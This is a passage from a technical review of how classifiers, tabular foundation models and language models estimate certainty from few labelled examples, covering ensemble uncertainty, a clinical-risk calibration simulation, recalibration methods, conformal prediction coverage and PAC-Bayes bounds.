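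Over a narrower range, it can be unclear even whether uncertainty rises or falls. *Few-Shot Multimodal Medical Imaging* (2025) used dropout to estimate uncertainty with 5, 10, 20 and 40 shots (labelled examples, usually counted per class). The paper describes the uncertainty as decreasing, but its figures are 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0005 and 0.0004. Accuracy was 86% at 5 shots and between 89% and 92% afterwards, so uncertainty doubled between 5 and 10 shots, where accuracy improved most.

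Larger datasets give smoother results. Rosso and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty usually fell with data along a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cuts it by about the same proportion. Their CIFAR-10 tests used at least 12,500 images, a quarter of the data. Even with that many images, uncertainty rose when they combined dropout with a training method that favours solutions insensitive to small changes in the weights. *JUCAL* (2026) adjusted the epistemic and noise parts of an ensemble's uncertainty together. The epistemic part then fell with more data on all six datasets when the ensemble was large, and on five when it was smaller.

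### Errors that every model shares

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all make. If five networks all give an input a 90% chance of being positive, their estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, even if the true rate is 50%. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call such shared error invisible. In their small language models, disagreement changed little with further data after an initial phase. They also found that networks disagree less when they share more of their early training. This counts against methods that explore only parameters near those of one trained network.

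Network size has a similar effect. In tests by Fellaji and colleagues, larger networks usually showed less epistemic uncertainty with the same data, although they can fit those data in more ways. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* suggests that a large network behaves like an average of many smaller ones, and averages of many models resemble each other. A teacher who switches to a larger network could therefore see less uncertainty without adding any examples.

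*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports an extreme case in graph neural networks, which learn from linked data. The ensemble members made similar predictions even on unfamiliar inputs where errors grew. On one dataset, a Gaussian process gave much higher estimates of epistemic uncertainty and had a better log loss as a result.

Because of these gaps, Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic uncertainty as a lower limit on the uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove. In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) gives a partial reply. He accepts that the spread of an ensemble's predictions can't reveal the ensemble's bias, but argues that we can still test whether the spread is the right size. Among inputs that receive the same set of predictions, the variance of those predictions should equal their average squared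 distance from the true frequency of positives.

Bayesian logistic regression passed this test almost perfectly on two overlapping normal clusters, which satisfy its assumptions. It did poorly on CIFAR-10, which violates them. Of the ensemble and Bayesian methods, a random forest had the largest error on both datasets. On the clusters, the forest's error fell from 0.07 with 10 training examples to 0.007 with more than 50.

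The test needs many labelled cases, and a model can pass it without having learned to tell one input from another. If 70% of inputs are positive and every member of an ensemble always predicts a 70% chance of a positive, the ensemble gets a perfect score, because its variance and its distance from the true frequency are both zero.

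## Does pretraining give trustworthy certainty from few examples?

A Bayesian learner's certainty is only as reliable as its prior, and neural networks often approximate Bayesian averaging badly when examples are few. Tabular foundation models address both problems by training on millions of simulated tables before receiving the user's data. Large language models can also use a few labelled examples without further training, but they were trained on ordinary text. Pretraining on tables reduces over-confidence in small samples, whereas giving a language model more examples usually improves its answers more than its calibration.

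### Training on simulated tables

*Tabular foundation models for non-tabular tasks* (Nakerst, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) explains how these models work. A simulator draws a random network of causes and effects between columns and fills a table with data that follow it. The training program hides the labels of some rows, and a neural network learns to predict them from the other rows. After training on millions of such tables, the neural network's weights stay fixed. A user supplies a table of labelled examples plus a new row without a label, and the neural network gives a probability for each possible label in a single pass.

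Training lowers the log loss on the hidden labels. Let *p* be the exact Bayesian probability of a label *y* for a row *x*, given the simulator and the visible rows *D*, and let *q* be the network's probability. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln q(y\mid x,D)\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{entropy of }p\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

The network can't change the first part. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the best possible network gives the Bayesian answer. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) credits this proof to Müller and colleagues (2021).

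For example, suppose each simulated table is a series of flips of one coin, whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Among the tables that start with three heads, the fourth flip is heads 80% of the time, so a network gets the lowest loss by answering 80%. This is the answer Laplace's rule gives, and the network learns to give it without anyone programming the rule in.

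With wider tables, a network can also learn how often a perfect fit is a coincidence. Suppose one feature decides the label in half the simulated tables, and the labels are random in the other half. If exactly one of 401 features perfectly separates the labels in a table of ten examples, five of them positive, there is a 56% chance that this feature decides the label. The network should then be 78% certain of a new prediction, because the feature will predict correctly every time if it decides the label and half the time if it doesn't. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

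| Other features | Best certainty if half the simulated tables follow a rule | Best certainty if nine in ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 92% | 99% |
| 400 | 78% | 96% |

XGBoost's default settings would give 75% regardless of the number of other features. This is the main reason to expect pretraining to help with small samples. But the two columns differ by 18 points in the last row, and ten examples are too few to tell which simulator is closer to the user's task. The calculation also assumes a perfectly trained network, while a real one only approximates the Bayesian answer.

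After training, developers can also change the percentages with a setting called the softmax temperature. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. With two classes, a temperature of 0.9 multiplies the log-odds by 1.11, which turns 90% into 92% and 3% into 2.1%. If the model was calibrated at a temperature of 1, this change lowers its calibration slope to 0.9 and makes it slightly over-confident, however much data the user provides.

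### A simulation with known risks

The most direct test of these models' calibration is Ebrahim's simulation of patients. On 8 October 2026, before the main run, Ebrahim registered the methods and the rules for judging the results. The simulation compares three tabular foundation models (TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2) with the penalized logistic regression that was over-confident with 200 patients in the earlier example. It also includes LightGBM, a boosted-tree program similar to XGBoost.

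The 48 core scenarios combine four training sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients), three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%) and four relationships between eight features and the risk. One relationship has exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The others add curved effects, interactions between features, or a different conversion from scores to probabilities. Because the patients were simulated, Ebrahim knew each one's true risk and could measure calibration without the noise of yes-or-no outcomes.

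With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, the logistic regression and TabICLv2 were both over-confident, with median slopes of 0.72 to 0.75 and 0.83 to 0.85, respectively. TabPFN-3.5 was slightly under-confident, with median slopes between 1.02 and 1.19 across the scenarios with 200 and 500 patients. Mitra-v2's slope was close to 1 in half of those scenarios and too uncertain to classify in the rest.

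A median slope near 1 can hide errors in both directions, though. If half the training samples give a slope of 0.8 and half give 1.25, the median is near 1, but each user has only one sample, so every user's slope is off. Ebrahim therefore also compared how far each model's slope was from 1 on the same training samples. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, the estimates all favoured the foundation models, but most were too imprecise to show an advantage beyond the 10% margin Ebrahim had set in advance.

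Each foundation model's slope was equivalent to the logistic regression's in 36 or 37 of the 48 scenarios. Each was clearly better in only four, all with 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. The remaining comparisons were inconclusive. The margins for equivalence are so wide that when Ebrahim entered the true risks as if they were another model's predictions, even they counted as only equivalent to logistic regression in 17 scenarios.

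### Why 3,000 patients often weren't enough

Ebrahim also set a standard for individual fitted models. A model's average predicted risk had to be within one percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at the 3% event rate), its slope between 0.9 and 1.1, and its intercept within 0.1 of zero. The table shows how many of the models trained on 3,000 patients met this standard, with ranges covering the four types of risk.

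| Event rate | Logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

Many models failed even with 3,000 patients, including logistic regressions with exactly the right form. Pretraining can supply a reasonable starting assumption but not the missing information about the task.

TabICLv2 did much worse because its developers set the temperature to 0.9. At the 10% event rate, the average gap between its predicted risks and the true ones was 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points with 1,000 patients. With 3,000, the gap was 1.3 points, compared with 0.7 for TabPFN-3.5. When Ebrahim raised TabICLv2's temperature to 1, the share of its models that met the standard with 3,000 patients rose from 8–13% to 62–71%.

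At event rates of 3% and 10%, the share of TabICLv2 models that met the standard fell once the training set grew beyond 1,000 patients. The fixed temperature probably explains this too. Some models trained on fewer patients fall within the limits by chance, but as the training set grows, the estimates become less noisy and nearly all the models end up with the same slightly wrong slope and intercept.

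### What the simulation says about boosted trees

Ebrahim gave LightGBM more help than most comparisons do. Cross-validation chose its tree size, and Platt scaling corrected its percentages by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the model's log-odds. Ebrahim's text gives only limits on LightGBM's calibration after this correction. With 200 patients, LightGBM was better calibrated than the worst method, a flexible extension of logistic regression whose average gap was 4.3 to 5.3 points. The penalized logistic regression's gap was 1.8 to 4.0 points.

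With 200 patients and a 3% event rate, LightGBM failed to produce usable predictions so often that Ebrahim didn't rate it. With 3,000 patients at the same event rate, at most half of the LightGBM models met the calibration standard. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether the foundation models were better or worse calibrated than boosted trees such as LightGBM.

### When the designs are random

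Using eight features favours logistic regression. In a second set of simulations, Ebrahim drew 1,000 designs at random, with 4 to 30 features, 150 to 4,000 patients and event rates from 2% to 40%. Ebrahim simulated each design only once and therefore used a statistical model to smooth the results across similar designs.

The foundation models' average gap from the true risks was more than one point smaller than logistic regression's in 25% to 38% of the designs, mostly those with few patients and many features. It was never more than one point larger. This fits the earlier theory that logistic regression becomes more overconfident as the ratio of features to examples grows.

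The smoothed results, however, matched only 12 to 15 of the original 48 scenarios. They predicted a larger advantage for foundation models with 200 patients, and small losses with 3,000 that the original scenarios didn't show. Part of the disagreement came from the smoothing. When Ebrahim allowed the effect of sample size to depend on the number of features, the matches rose to between 26 and 29.

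In exploratory tests on real patients, TabPFN-3.5's advantage was also largest in small samples. When predicting death within 14 days of a stroke, its calibration error was 2.4 points lower than logistic regression's with 200 training patients, but only 0.05 points lower with 3,000. All the models did poorly when the event rate differed between training and testing. When they were trained on patients with an 80% rate of death or dependency and tested on patients with a 55% rate, their errors were 20 to 22 points.

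### Recalibration with 100 or 500 extra patients

Ebrahim recalibrated the models on new labelled cases. Refitting either the intercept alone or the intercept and slope together usually worked best. With 500 extra patients, refitting both reduced the 20-to-22-point error on the stroke patients to between 1.4 and 2.3 points. In a simulated scenario with 200 training patients and a 3% event rate, it cut the logistic regression's average gap from 1.9 points to 0.8.

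Recalibrating on only 100 extra patients could make calibration worse. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, TabPFN-3.5 trained on 500 patients had an average gap of 1.5 points, and recalibrating on 100 more increased it to 3.5. Those 100 patients include only about ten events, so the correction itself is estimated from very little data. Even 500 extra patients made calibration worse when the model had already been trained on 3,000 patients of the same kind. The average gap grew by 0.4 to 1.1 points for the logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2, and by up to 0.5 points for TabICLv2.

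Ebrahim also tried recalibrating only when a statistical test detected a problem, then checking the corrected model with a second test. When the second test still detected a problem, it was correct 86% to 88% of the time. But when it detected none, about half of the corrected models still fell short of the standard, so passing was weak evidence of good calibration.

### Why benchmarks favour foundation models more

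Zhang and colleagues compared TabPFN v2.5 with eight other learners on images, texts and sounds, which other pretrained networks had first turned into lists of numbers. The table shows the results for ten-class tasks. Each cell gives the average accuracy, followed by the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points.

| Learner | 50 or 200 training examples | 500 or 1,000 | 4,000 or 10,000 |
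|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 78.3%, 4.7 | 86.8%, 2.7 | 92.3%, 1.9 |
| Logistic regression | 81.2%, 8.9 | 85.3%, 5.5 | 90.3%, 2.2 |
| LightGBM | 73.2%, 10.5 | 82.8%, 9.2 | 90.2%, 4.4 |
| XGBoost | 68.5%, 10.7 | 81.5%, 4.9 | 89.5%, 3.1 |
| Random forest | 76.6%, 27.4 | 83.0%, 18.9 | 89.4%, 14.2 |

These figures also imply that TabPFN's average certainty rose with its accuracy. A model's average certainty can't differ from its accuracy by more than its ECE, which puts TabPFN's in three ranges that don't overlap: 73.6% to 83.0% in the smallest group, 84.1% to 89.5% in the middle one, and 90.4% to 94.2% in the largest. The forest's ECE is too large to support the same conclusion.

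This is good evidence of tracking across large increases in data, averaged over many tasks. It doesn't show what happens on a single task when a teacher adds one example. The groups also contain somewhat different datasets, because the smaller datasets didn't have enough examples for the larger training sizes.

The forest must have been under-confident on some inputs. If it had always been over-confident, its accuracy of 76.6% and ECE of 27.4 points would imply an average certainty of 104%. Its ECE rose from 12.8 points with 8 or 16 features to 28.3 with 64 or 96, while TabPFN's rose only from 3.1 to 3.8. The forest's increase fits the earlier explanation that its votes become more random when each split considers mostly uninformative features.

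TabPFN's advantage was less clear with the fewest examples. With five per class, or 10 to 50 in total, it averaged 74.2% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for logistic regression. It had the lowest ECE of all the learners only with 20 or more examples per class, though it had the lowest log loss at every sample size.

Zhang and colleagues mostly used the other learners' probabilities uncorrected, whereas Ebrahim corrected LightGBM's, which accounts for part of the difference between the two studies. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted every learner's temperature by cross-validation, using at least 100 examples per class, the others' ECE fell to about the level of unadjusted TabPFN. TabPFN still had better log loss and accuracy, so better calibration was not its only advantage.

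The comparison also depends on the baseline and the task. Ebrahim's main comparison was with a logistic regression designed for rare events, using eight features that mostly suited that method. The ten-class tasks had many more features per example and less noise. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), who built a software library for tabular foundation models, write that early results suggest the models are better calibrated than classical ensembles, especially with little data. The models can be better calibrated than ensembles such as ordinary boosted trees while a good logistic regression does about as well as they do.

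Differences in measurement explain why TabICLv2 can look excellent in one study and poor in another. Tanna, Desai and colleagues (2026) found in *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* that TabICLv2 had the lowest ECE, 2.4 points, of the models and ensembles they tested on a standard set of tables. In Ebrahim's simulation, TabICLv2's temperature setting added roughly 0.6 points to the average gap at the 10% event rate. An error that small shows up clearly only when the true risks are known. It is hard to detect from observed labels, especially since ECE tends to be too high on small test sets.

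Tanna and colleagues also found that six tabular foundation models tended to be right and wrong on the same inputs. They measured this with a statistic that averaged 0.96, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they overlap as much as possible. They attribute the overlap to similar training on simulated tables. A user who gets the same answer from two of these models therefore has little extra reason to trust it.

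Further training on the user's own examples can also damage calibration. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 155 datasets. Updating all the weights raised the ECE of TabICL, TabICLv2's predecessor, from 2.2 points to 7.7, but hardly changed TabPFN's. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows, most of the models were more accurate without the extra training.

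### Language models with examples in the prompt

A language model can also learn a task from examples without changing its weights. A user might write five comments, each followed by "toxic" or "not toxic", and then a sixth comment without a label. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token. Comparing the probabilities of the two labels gives a measure of its certainty.

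Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, tested calibration with 3 to 15 examples on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and answering medical questions. Accuracy usually rose as they added examples, but calibration improved only slightly. For three small open models, the average expected calibration error was 19.0 points with 3 to 10 examples and 18.1 points with 5 to 15.

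The models differed far more from each other, as the table shows. It compares examples chosen at random with examples chosen for similarity to the new input. The Gemini results cover four of the eight tasks and use five, six or eight examples.

| Model | ECE with random examples | ECE with similar examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 points | 18.3 points |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9 points | 18.0 points |
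| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 points | 10.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2 points | 8.3 points |

A model's confidence can still track its accuracy when its calibration error barely changes, since it may be over-confident by a constant amount. More worryingly, on a task where the model had to decide when to use a software tool, calibration error grew with more examples while accuracy stayed about the same. If over-confidence caused the error, the model was becoming more certain without becoming more accurate.

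Dhar and colleagues got much better results by using the prompt's examples as a small test. Before the model is given the fourth example's label, it can predict that label from the first three examples, and it can do the same for each later example. Dhar and colleagues trained a small separate network to turn this record of right and wrong predictions into a corrected certainty. The network reduced the average ECE of the three open models from 18.1 points to 5.4, on tasks and language models not used in its training. All the correction methods they compared worked better with more examples, since each example adds a test case.

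This improvement relies on the small network having already learned from three other language models on ten other tasks, much as a tabular foundation model learns from simulated tables. A user could not have trained the network on ten examples alone.

### Stated certainty and token probabilities

A user can also ask a language model to state its certainty as a percentage. Researchers disagree about whether these percentages are better than token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study in which stated percentages were better calibrated, another in which token probabilities were better for less common questions, and a third in which agreement between repeated answers did better than stated percentages. It also shows that which approach does best can depend on the method of measurement, even when the answers are the same.

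Stated percentages are a poor guide to small changes in a model's chance of being right because models use only a few values. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found at most 12 different values on each dataset it tested, and only 8 on one. If a model uses only 85%, 90% and 95%, and its true chance of being right rises from 91% to 94%, the stated percentage either stays the same or rises by five points.

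As a remedy, the same paper proposes averaging the percentages the model could have written, weighted by the probabilities of their digits. If a model had a 70% chance of writing 95% and a 30% chance of writing 85%, the average is 92%. This produced at least 630 different values per dataset. In one case, a user who wanted 98% accuracy would have had to set aside 28.1% of the inputs as too uncertain, instead of 39.7%.

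A model's stated certainty also carries information beyond its token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined a Gemma model's internal activity just after it finished an answer. That activity explained 38% of the variation in stated certainty beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. Stated certainty and token probabilities may therefore be more useful together than separately.

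A few examples in the prompt don't reliably improve stated certainty. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with three examples in the prompt and with none. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) for general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset.

| Model | General knowledge, no examples | General knowledge, three examples | Mathematics, no examples | Mathematics, three examples |
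|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.246 | 0.272 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

The examples improved the scores slightly in mathematics but worsened them in general knowledge, most clearly for Qwen3. The choice of model mattered much more. The paper also tested asking the model whether its proposed answer is true and using the probability it assigns to "true". On general knowledge, this was much better than stated certainty for Olmo, at 0.170, but much worse for the other two models. In mathematics, stated certainty was better for all three. A user would therefore need labelled answers from the task itself to know which measure to trust.

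## Can a small labelled sample correct or guarantee the certainty?

Besides showing which measure of certainty to trust, labelled examples let a user recalibrate the model or guarantee a limit on its errors. Both work well with a thousand labels. With 20 or 30, simple corrections are noisy, flexible ones can do serious damage, and the guarantees are weak.

### Recalibration methods

Recalibration leaves the model unchanged and fits a curve from its output to the labels of examples the model didn't train on. The methods differ mainly in how many parameters they estimate.

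| Method | What it fits | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One factor that stretches or shrinks all log-odds | 1 |
| Platt scaling | A slope and an intercept | 2 |
| Beta calibration | Separate slopes for probabilities near 0 and near 1, and an intercept | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | Any step curve that never goes down | Up to one per calibration example |
| Venn–Abers prediction | Two such step curves for each new input | Up to one per calibration example, twice |

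John Platt designed his method for raw scores, not probabilities. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, point out that Platt's curve can't leave probabilities unchanged, so it distorts a model that was already well calibrated. Converting the probabilities to log-odds first solves this, because a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 then change nothing.

Even one number is hard to estimate from 20 labels. Suppose a model gives every input a certainty of 90% and is right 90% of the time. Temperature scaling will replace the 90% with the share of the 20 calibration examples that the model got right. There is a 12% chance that it got all 20 right, which pushes the certainty toward 100%, and a 13% chance that it got 16 or fewer right, which lowers the certainty to 80% or less. In Ebrahim's simulation, recalibrating on 100 patients likewise made a model worse.

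### Why flexible corrections fail

Isotonic regression sorts the calibration examples by the model's probability and averages neighbouring labels wherever the fitted probabilities would otherwise decrease. The table shows the result for ten invented examples, where 1 is a positive label.

| Position in the sorted list | 1–3 | 4–5 | 6–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
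| Corrected probability | 0% | 50% | 67% | 100% |

Any new input that the model rates as highly as the last two examples now gets 100%, based on two labels. The correction was meant to remove over-confidence, but it has caused the same problem as the small decision-tree leaf.

Shaker and Hüllermeier measured the damage on 30 datasets of 130 to 14,980 records, using a tenth of each for calibration. The table shows the log loss of their forests (lower is better). The calibration set for the smallest dataset had 13 records, and only about one of them belonged to the rarer class.

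| Forest | Average log loss, 30 datasets | Log loss, smallest dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings, 100 trees | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Default settings, 500 trees | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Tuned settings, 100 trees | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Platt scaling | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Venn–Abers | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Beta calibration | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.02 | 1.87 |

Three parameters were already too many to fit on the smallest dataset. Growing 500 trees instead of 100 helped more than any correction did, and it used no labels. None of these forests was much use there, though, since always giving the rarer class a probability of 8.5%, its overall share, would have scored about 0.29.

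In a separate simulation with known probabilities, Shaker and Hüllermeier varied the size of the calibration set. Platt scaling and beta calibration needed fewer labels than Venn–Abers, which needed fewer than isotonic regression. Beta calibration did slightly better than Platt scaling there, probably because the simulation used squared error, which penalizes extreme mistakes less than log loss does. Even with as many calibration examples as training examples, no correction came as close to the true probabilities as a forest with well-chosen settings.

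### Venn–Abers prediction

Vovk and Petej introduced this method in *Venn-Abers predictors* (2012) to fix isotonic regression's poor calibration. It adds the new input to the calibration set twice, once labelled negative and once labelled positive, and runs isotonic regression each time. Suppose the model rates a new input above all ten examples in the earlier table. If the input is labelled negative, isotonic regression averages its label with those of the two positives at the top, which gives 67%. If it is labelled positive, the result is 100%, so the method outputs the range from 67% to 100%.

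*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) gives a common formula for turning the two ends, *p*₀ and *p*₁, into a single probability:

$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

Here Venn–Abers gives 75%, the same as Laplace's rule for two successes in two trials. This helps to explain why Venn–Abers did so much better than isotonic regression on small datasets.

Vovk and Petej proved that one of the method's two probabilities is calibrated, namely the one that assumed the correct label, but the user doesn't know which one that is. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* overstates this guarantee by describing the range between the two as certain to contain the true probability. Shaker and Hüllermeier claim only that this holds on average over datasets, under technical assumptions. A simple case shows that the stronger claim is wrong. Suppose half the inputs are certain to be positive and half are certain to be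 negative, but the model gives them all the same score. With five positives among ten calibration examples, the range is 45% to 55% for every input, while every true probability is 0% or 100%.

According to *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), the range widens when isotonic regression overfits a small calibration sample. A wide range indicates too few calibration labels, not too few training examples, so adding calibration labels can narrow it without improving the model.

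### Calibrating a forest on out-of-bag votes

A teacher with 30 labelled steps can hardly set any aside for calibration. With a random forest, the teacher doesn't have to, because the trees that didn't train on a step can vote on it. These out-of-bag votes are a fair substitute for predictions on new inputs, so all 30 steps can be used for both training and calibration.

Shaker and Hüllermeier compared calibrating on out-of-bag votes with calibrating on a separate set, using the same 30 datasets. Out-of-bag votes gave significantly better accuracy, Brier score and log loss for five of the six corrections they tested, including every one from the first table that they applied to forests. Results for calibration error were mixed, and Platt scaling did worse on that measure with out-of-bag votes. Other learners can save labels similarly through cross-validation, as the cross-Venn–Abers predictors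 do in *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015).

With very few examples, out-of-bag votes make the forest look worse than it is. Suppose ten examples are half positive and the features carry no information. A tree trained without a given positive example drew its data from the other four positives and five negatives, so it votes for the correct label on that example only about 44% of the time instead of 50%. With 30 examples, the figure is 48%.

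The other weakness appears when only one of the 30 steps shows an exception. Every tree that votes on that step out of bag was trained without an example of the exception, so the vote will probably be confident and wrong. The correction will then lower the forest's certainty everywhere, even if most of its trees have learned the exception.

### Conformal prediction with 19 examples

Conformal prediction replaces the percentage with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one, a rate known as coverage. For a target of 90% and 19 calibration examples, it works as follows:

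1. For each calibration example, take the probability that the model gives to the true label and subtract it from 1. This is the example's score, and a high score means a bad prediction.
2. Multiply the number of examples plus one by the target, and round up. Here 20 × 0.9 is 18.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the 18th as the threshold.
4. For a new input, work out the score that each possible label would have, and keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

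Suppose the three lowest probabilities that the model gave to true labels were 45%, 30% and 12%. Each score is one minus the probability, so the three highest scores are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.88. The threshold is the 18th of the 19 scores in increasing order, which is 0.70, so a label stays in the set if the model gives it at least 30%. A step rated 85% correct gets only the label "correct", while a step rated 60% correct gets both labels. A lower threshold can produce empty sets. At 0.40, a label needs at least 60%, so a step rated 55% correct gets neither label.

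If the new input comes from the same source as the calibration examples, its true label's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The set misses the true label only if that score comes 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%. The 90% guarantee therefore holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate. But with fewer than nine calibration examples, the rank in step 2 is higher than the number of scores, so the set must always include both labels to keep the guarantee.

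High coverage doesn't mean that single-label answers are reliable. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) stresses that two rules with the same coverage can differ in how often they give a single label and how often that label is wrong. Suppose coverage is 90% and the program gives both labels for 80% of inputs. Those sets always contain the correct label, so the errors, which make up 10% of all inputs, fall entirely within the other 20%, and the program is wrong half the time when it gives a single label.

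### Coverage for the sample in hand

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples the teacher might have drawn. The teacher has only one sample, and the coverage it gives may be higher or lower. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, derive how much coverage varies between samples.

Let *F*(*s*) be the share of future inputs whose true label has a score of at most *s*. If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of *n* scores, the coverage is *F* at that threshold. For scores without ties, the value of *F* at a randomly drawn score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Coverage therefore behaves like the *k*-th lowest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1. For it to equal *c*, *k* − 1 of the numbers must fall below *c*, one at *c*, and *n* − *k* above. Counting the ways this can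 happen gives the density

$$f(c)=\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\;c^{\,k-1}(1-c)^{\,n-k}$$

This is the Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*. Its mean is *k*/(*n* + 1), which for 19 examples is 18/20, the guaranteed 90%. The table shows its spread for three sample sizes.

| Calibration examples | Rank used | Standard deviation of coverage | Range containing 90% of samples | Chance of coverage below 90% |
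|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18th | 6.5 points | 77.4% to 98.1% | 42% |
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 84.8% to 94.5% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% | 48% |

Coverage falls below 90% almost as often with more examples, but by less. With 19 examples, about one sample in twelve gives coverage below 80%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution of coverage across samples, while the lower tail gives the chance of an unlucky sample. A teacher can't easily tell whether their sample is unlucky, because a finite test set adds its own error to any measurement of coverage, as *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out.

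### Corrections for small calibration sets

Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a different guarantee. The user chooses a minimum coverage and a confidence level for reaching it, and the program uses the Beta distribution to find the lowest rank that satisfies both. Zwart's Small-Sample Beta Correction does the same for classifiers.

To be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage with 100 calibration examples, the program has to use the 96th score instead of the 91st. With 1,000 examples, it has to use the 916th instead of the 901st. With 19, even the highest score gives only an 86% chance of reaching 90% coverage, and the most it can guarantee at 95% confidence is 85% coverage. The program needs at least 29 examples to be 95% sure of reaching 90% coverage.

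Higher thresholds let more labels into the sets, so the stronger guarantee means fewer definite answers. Zwart would measure how often the program gives a definite answer, and how often it is wrong, on a labelled sample not used to choose the threshold, but a teacher with 30 labels has no such sample.

Out-of-bag votes could again reduce the number of labels needed. *Projected random forests and conformal prediction of circular data* (2024) uses them to compute the scores from the training examples. But only about a third of the trees score each training example, while all of them score a new input, so the scores aren't strictly comparable and the simple counting argument doesn't apply.

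### Bounds on accuracy from the training data

A teacher may prefer a guaranteed minimum accuracy to a set of labels. The simplest way to get one is a test-set bound. If a model makes no errors on *m* held-out cases, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

$$1-\delta^{1/m}$$

With 30 labels, a teacher could train a model on 12 and test it on the other 18. If the model made no errors on the test, the teacher could say with 90% confidence that its error rate is at most 12%. If it made one error, that limit would rise to 20% using the exact calculation, called the binomial tail bound, or 24% using a simpler approximation, the Chernoff bound.

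PAC-Bayes bounds avoid setting data aside. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The user fixes a probability distribution *P* over rules before seeing the data. After training on all *N* examples, the learner outputs another distribution, *Q*, and makes each prediction with a rule drawn at random from it. Let *r̂* be the average error of those rules on the training data and *r* their true error. With confidence 1 − δ,

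$$\hat r\ln\frac{\hat r}{r}+(1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r}\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt N}{\delta}\right]$$

The left side measures the gap between training error and true error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right measures how far the learner moved from its starting distribution, so a learner that searched widely for a good fit gets a weaker guarantee.

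In the earlier case with 80,601 candidate rules, suppose *P* gives each rule the same probability and the learner picks one that fits 30 random examples perfectly. The divergence is ln 80,601, or 11.3, and the bound on the error rate is 41%, while the true error rate is close to zero. Unlike Laplace's rule, the bound accounts for the search through many rules, but the result is too weak to be useful.

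In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues tested how good such bounds could be under ideal conditions. They generated simple classification tasks with one feature and 30 or 60 examples each. They trained neural networks on 80,000 tasks to choose the *P* and *Q* that made the bounds as low as possible, and they trained another network for the test-set bounds. They then compared the results on 1,024 new tasks.

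The best PAC-Bayes bounds, for which the learner used 40% of the examples to choose *P* and all of them to choose *Q*, were slightly lower than the Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial tail bound, with 40% of the examples for training and 60% for testing, was lower still. Foong and colleagues partly explained this result by proving that no bound of the standard PAC-Bayes type can, on average, beat a certain limit. When the learner keeps its starting distribution, this limit is no better than the Chernoff bound.

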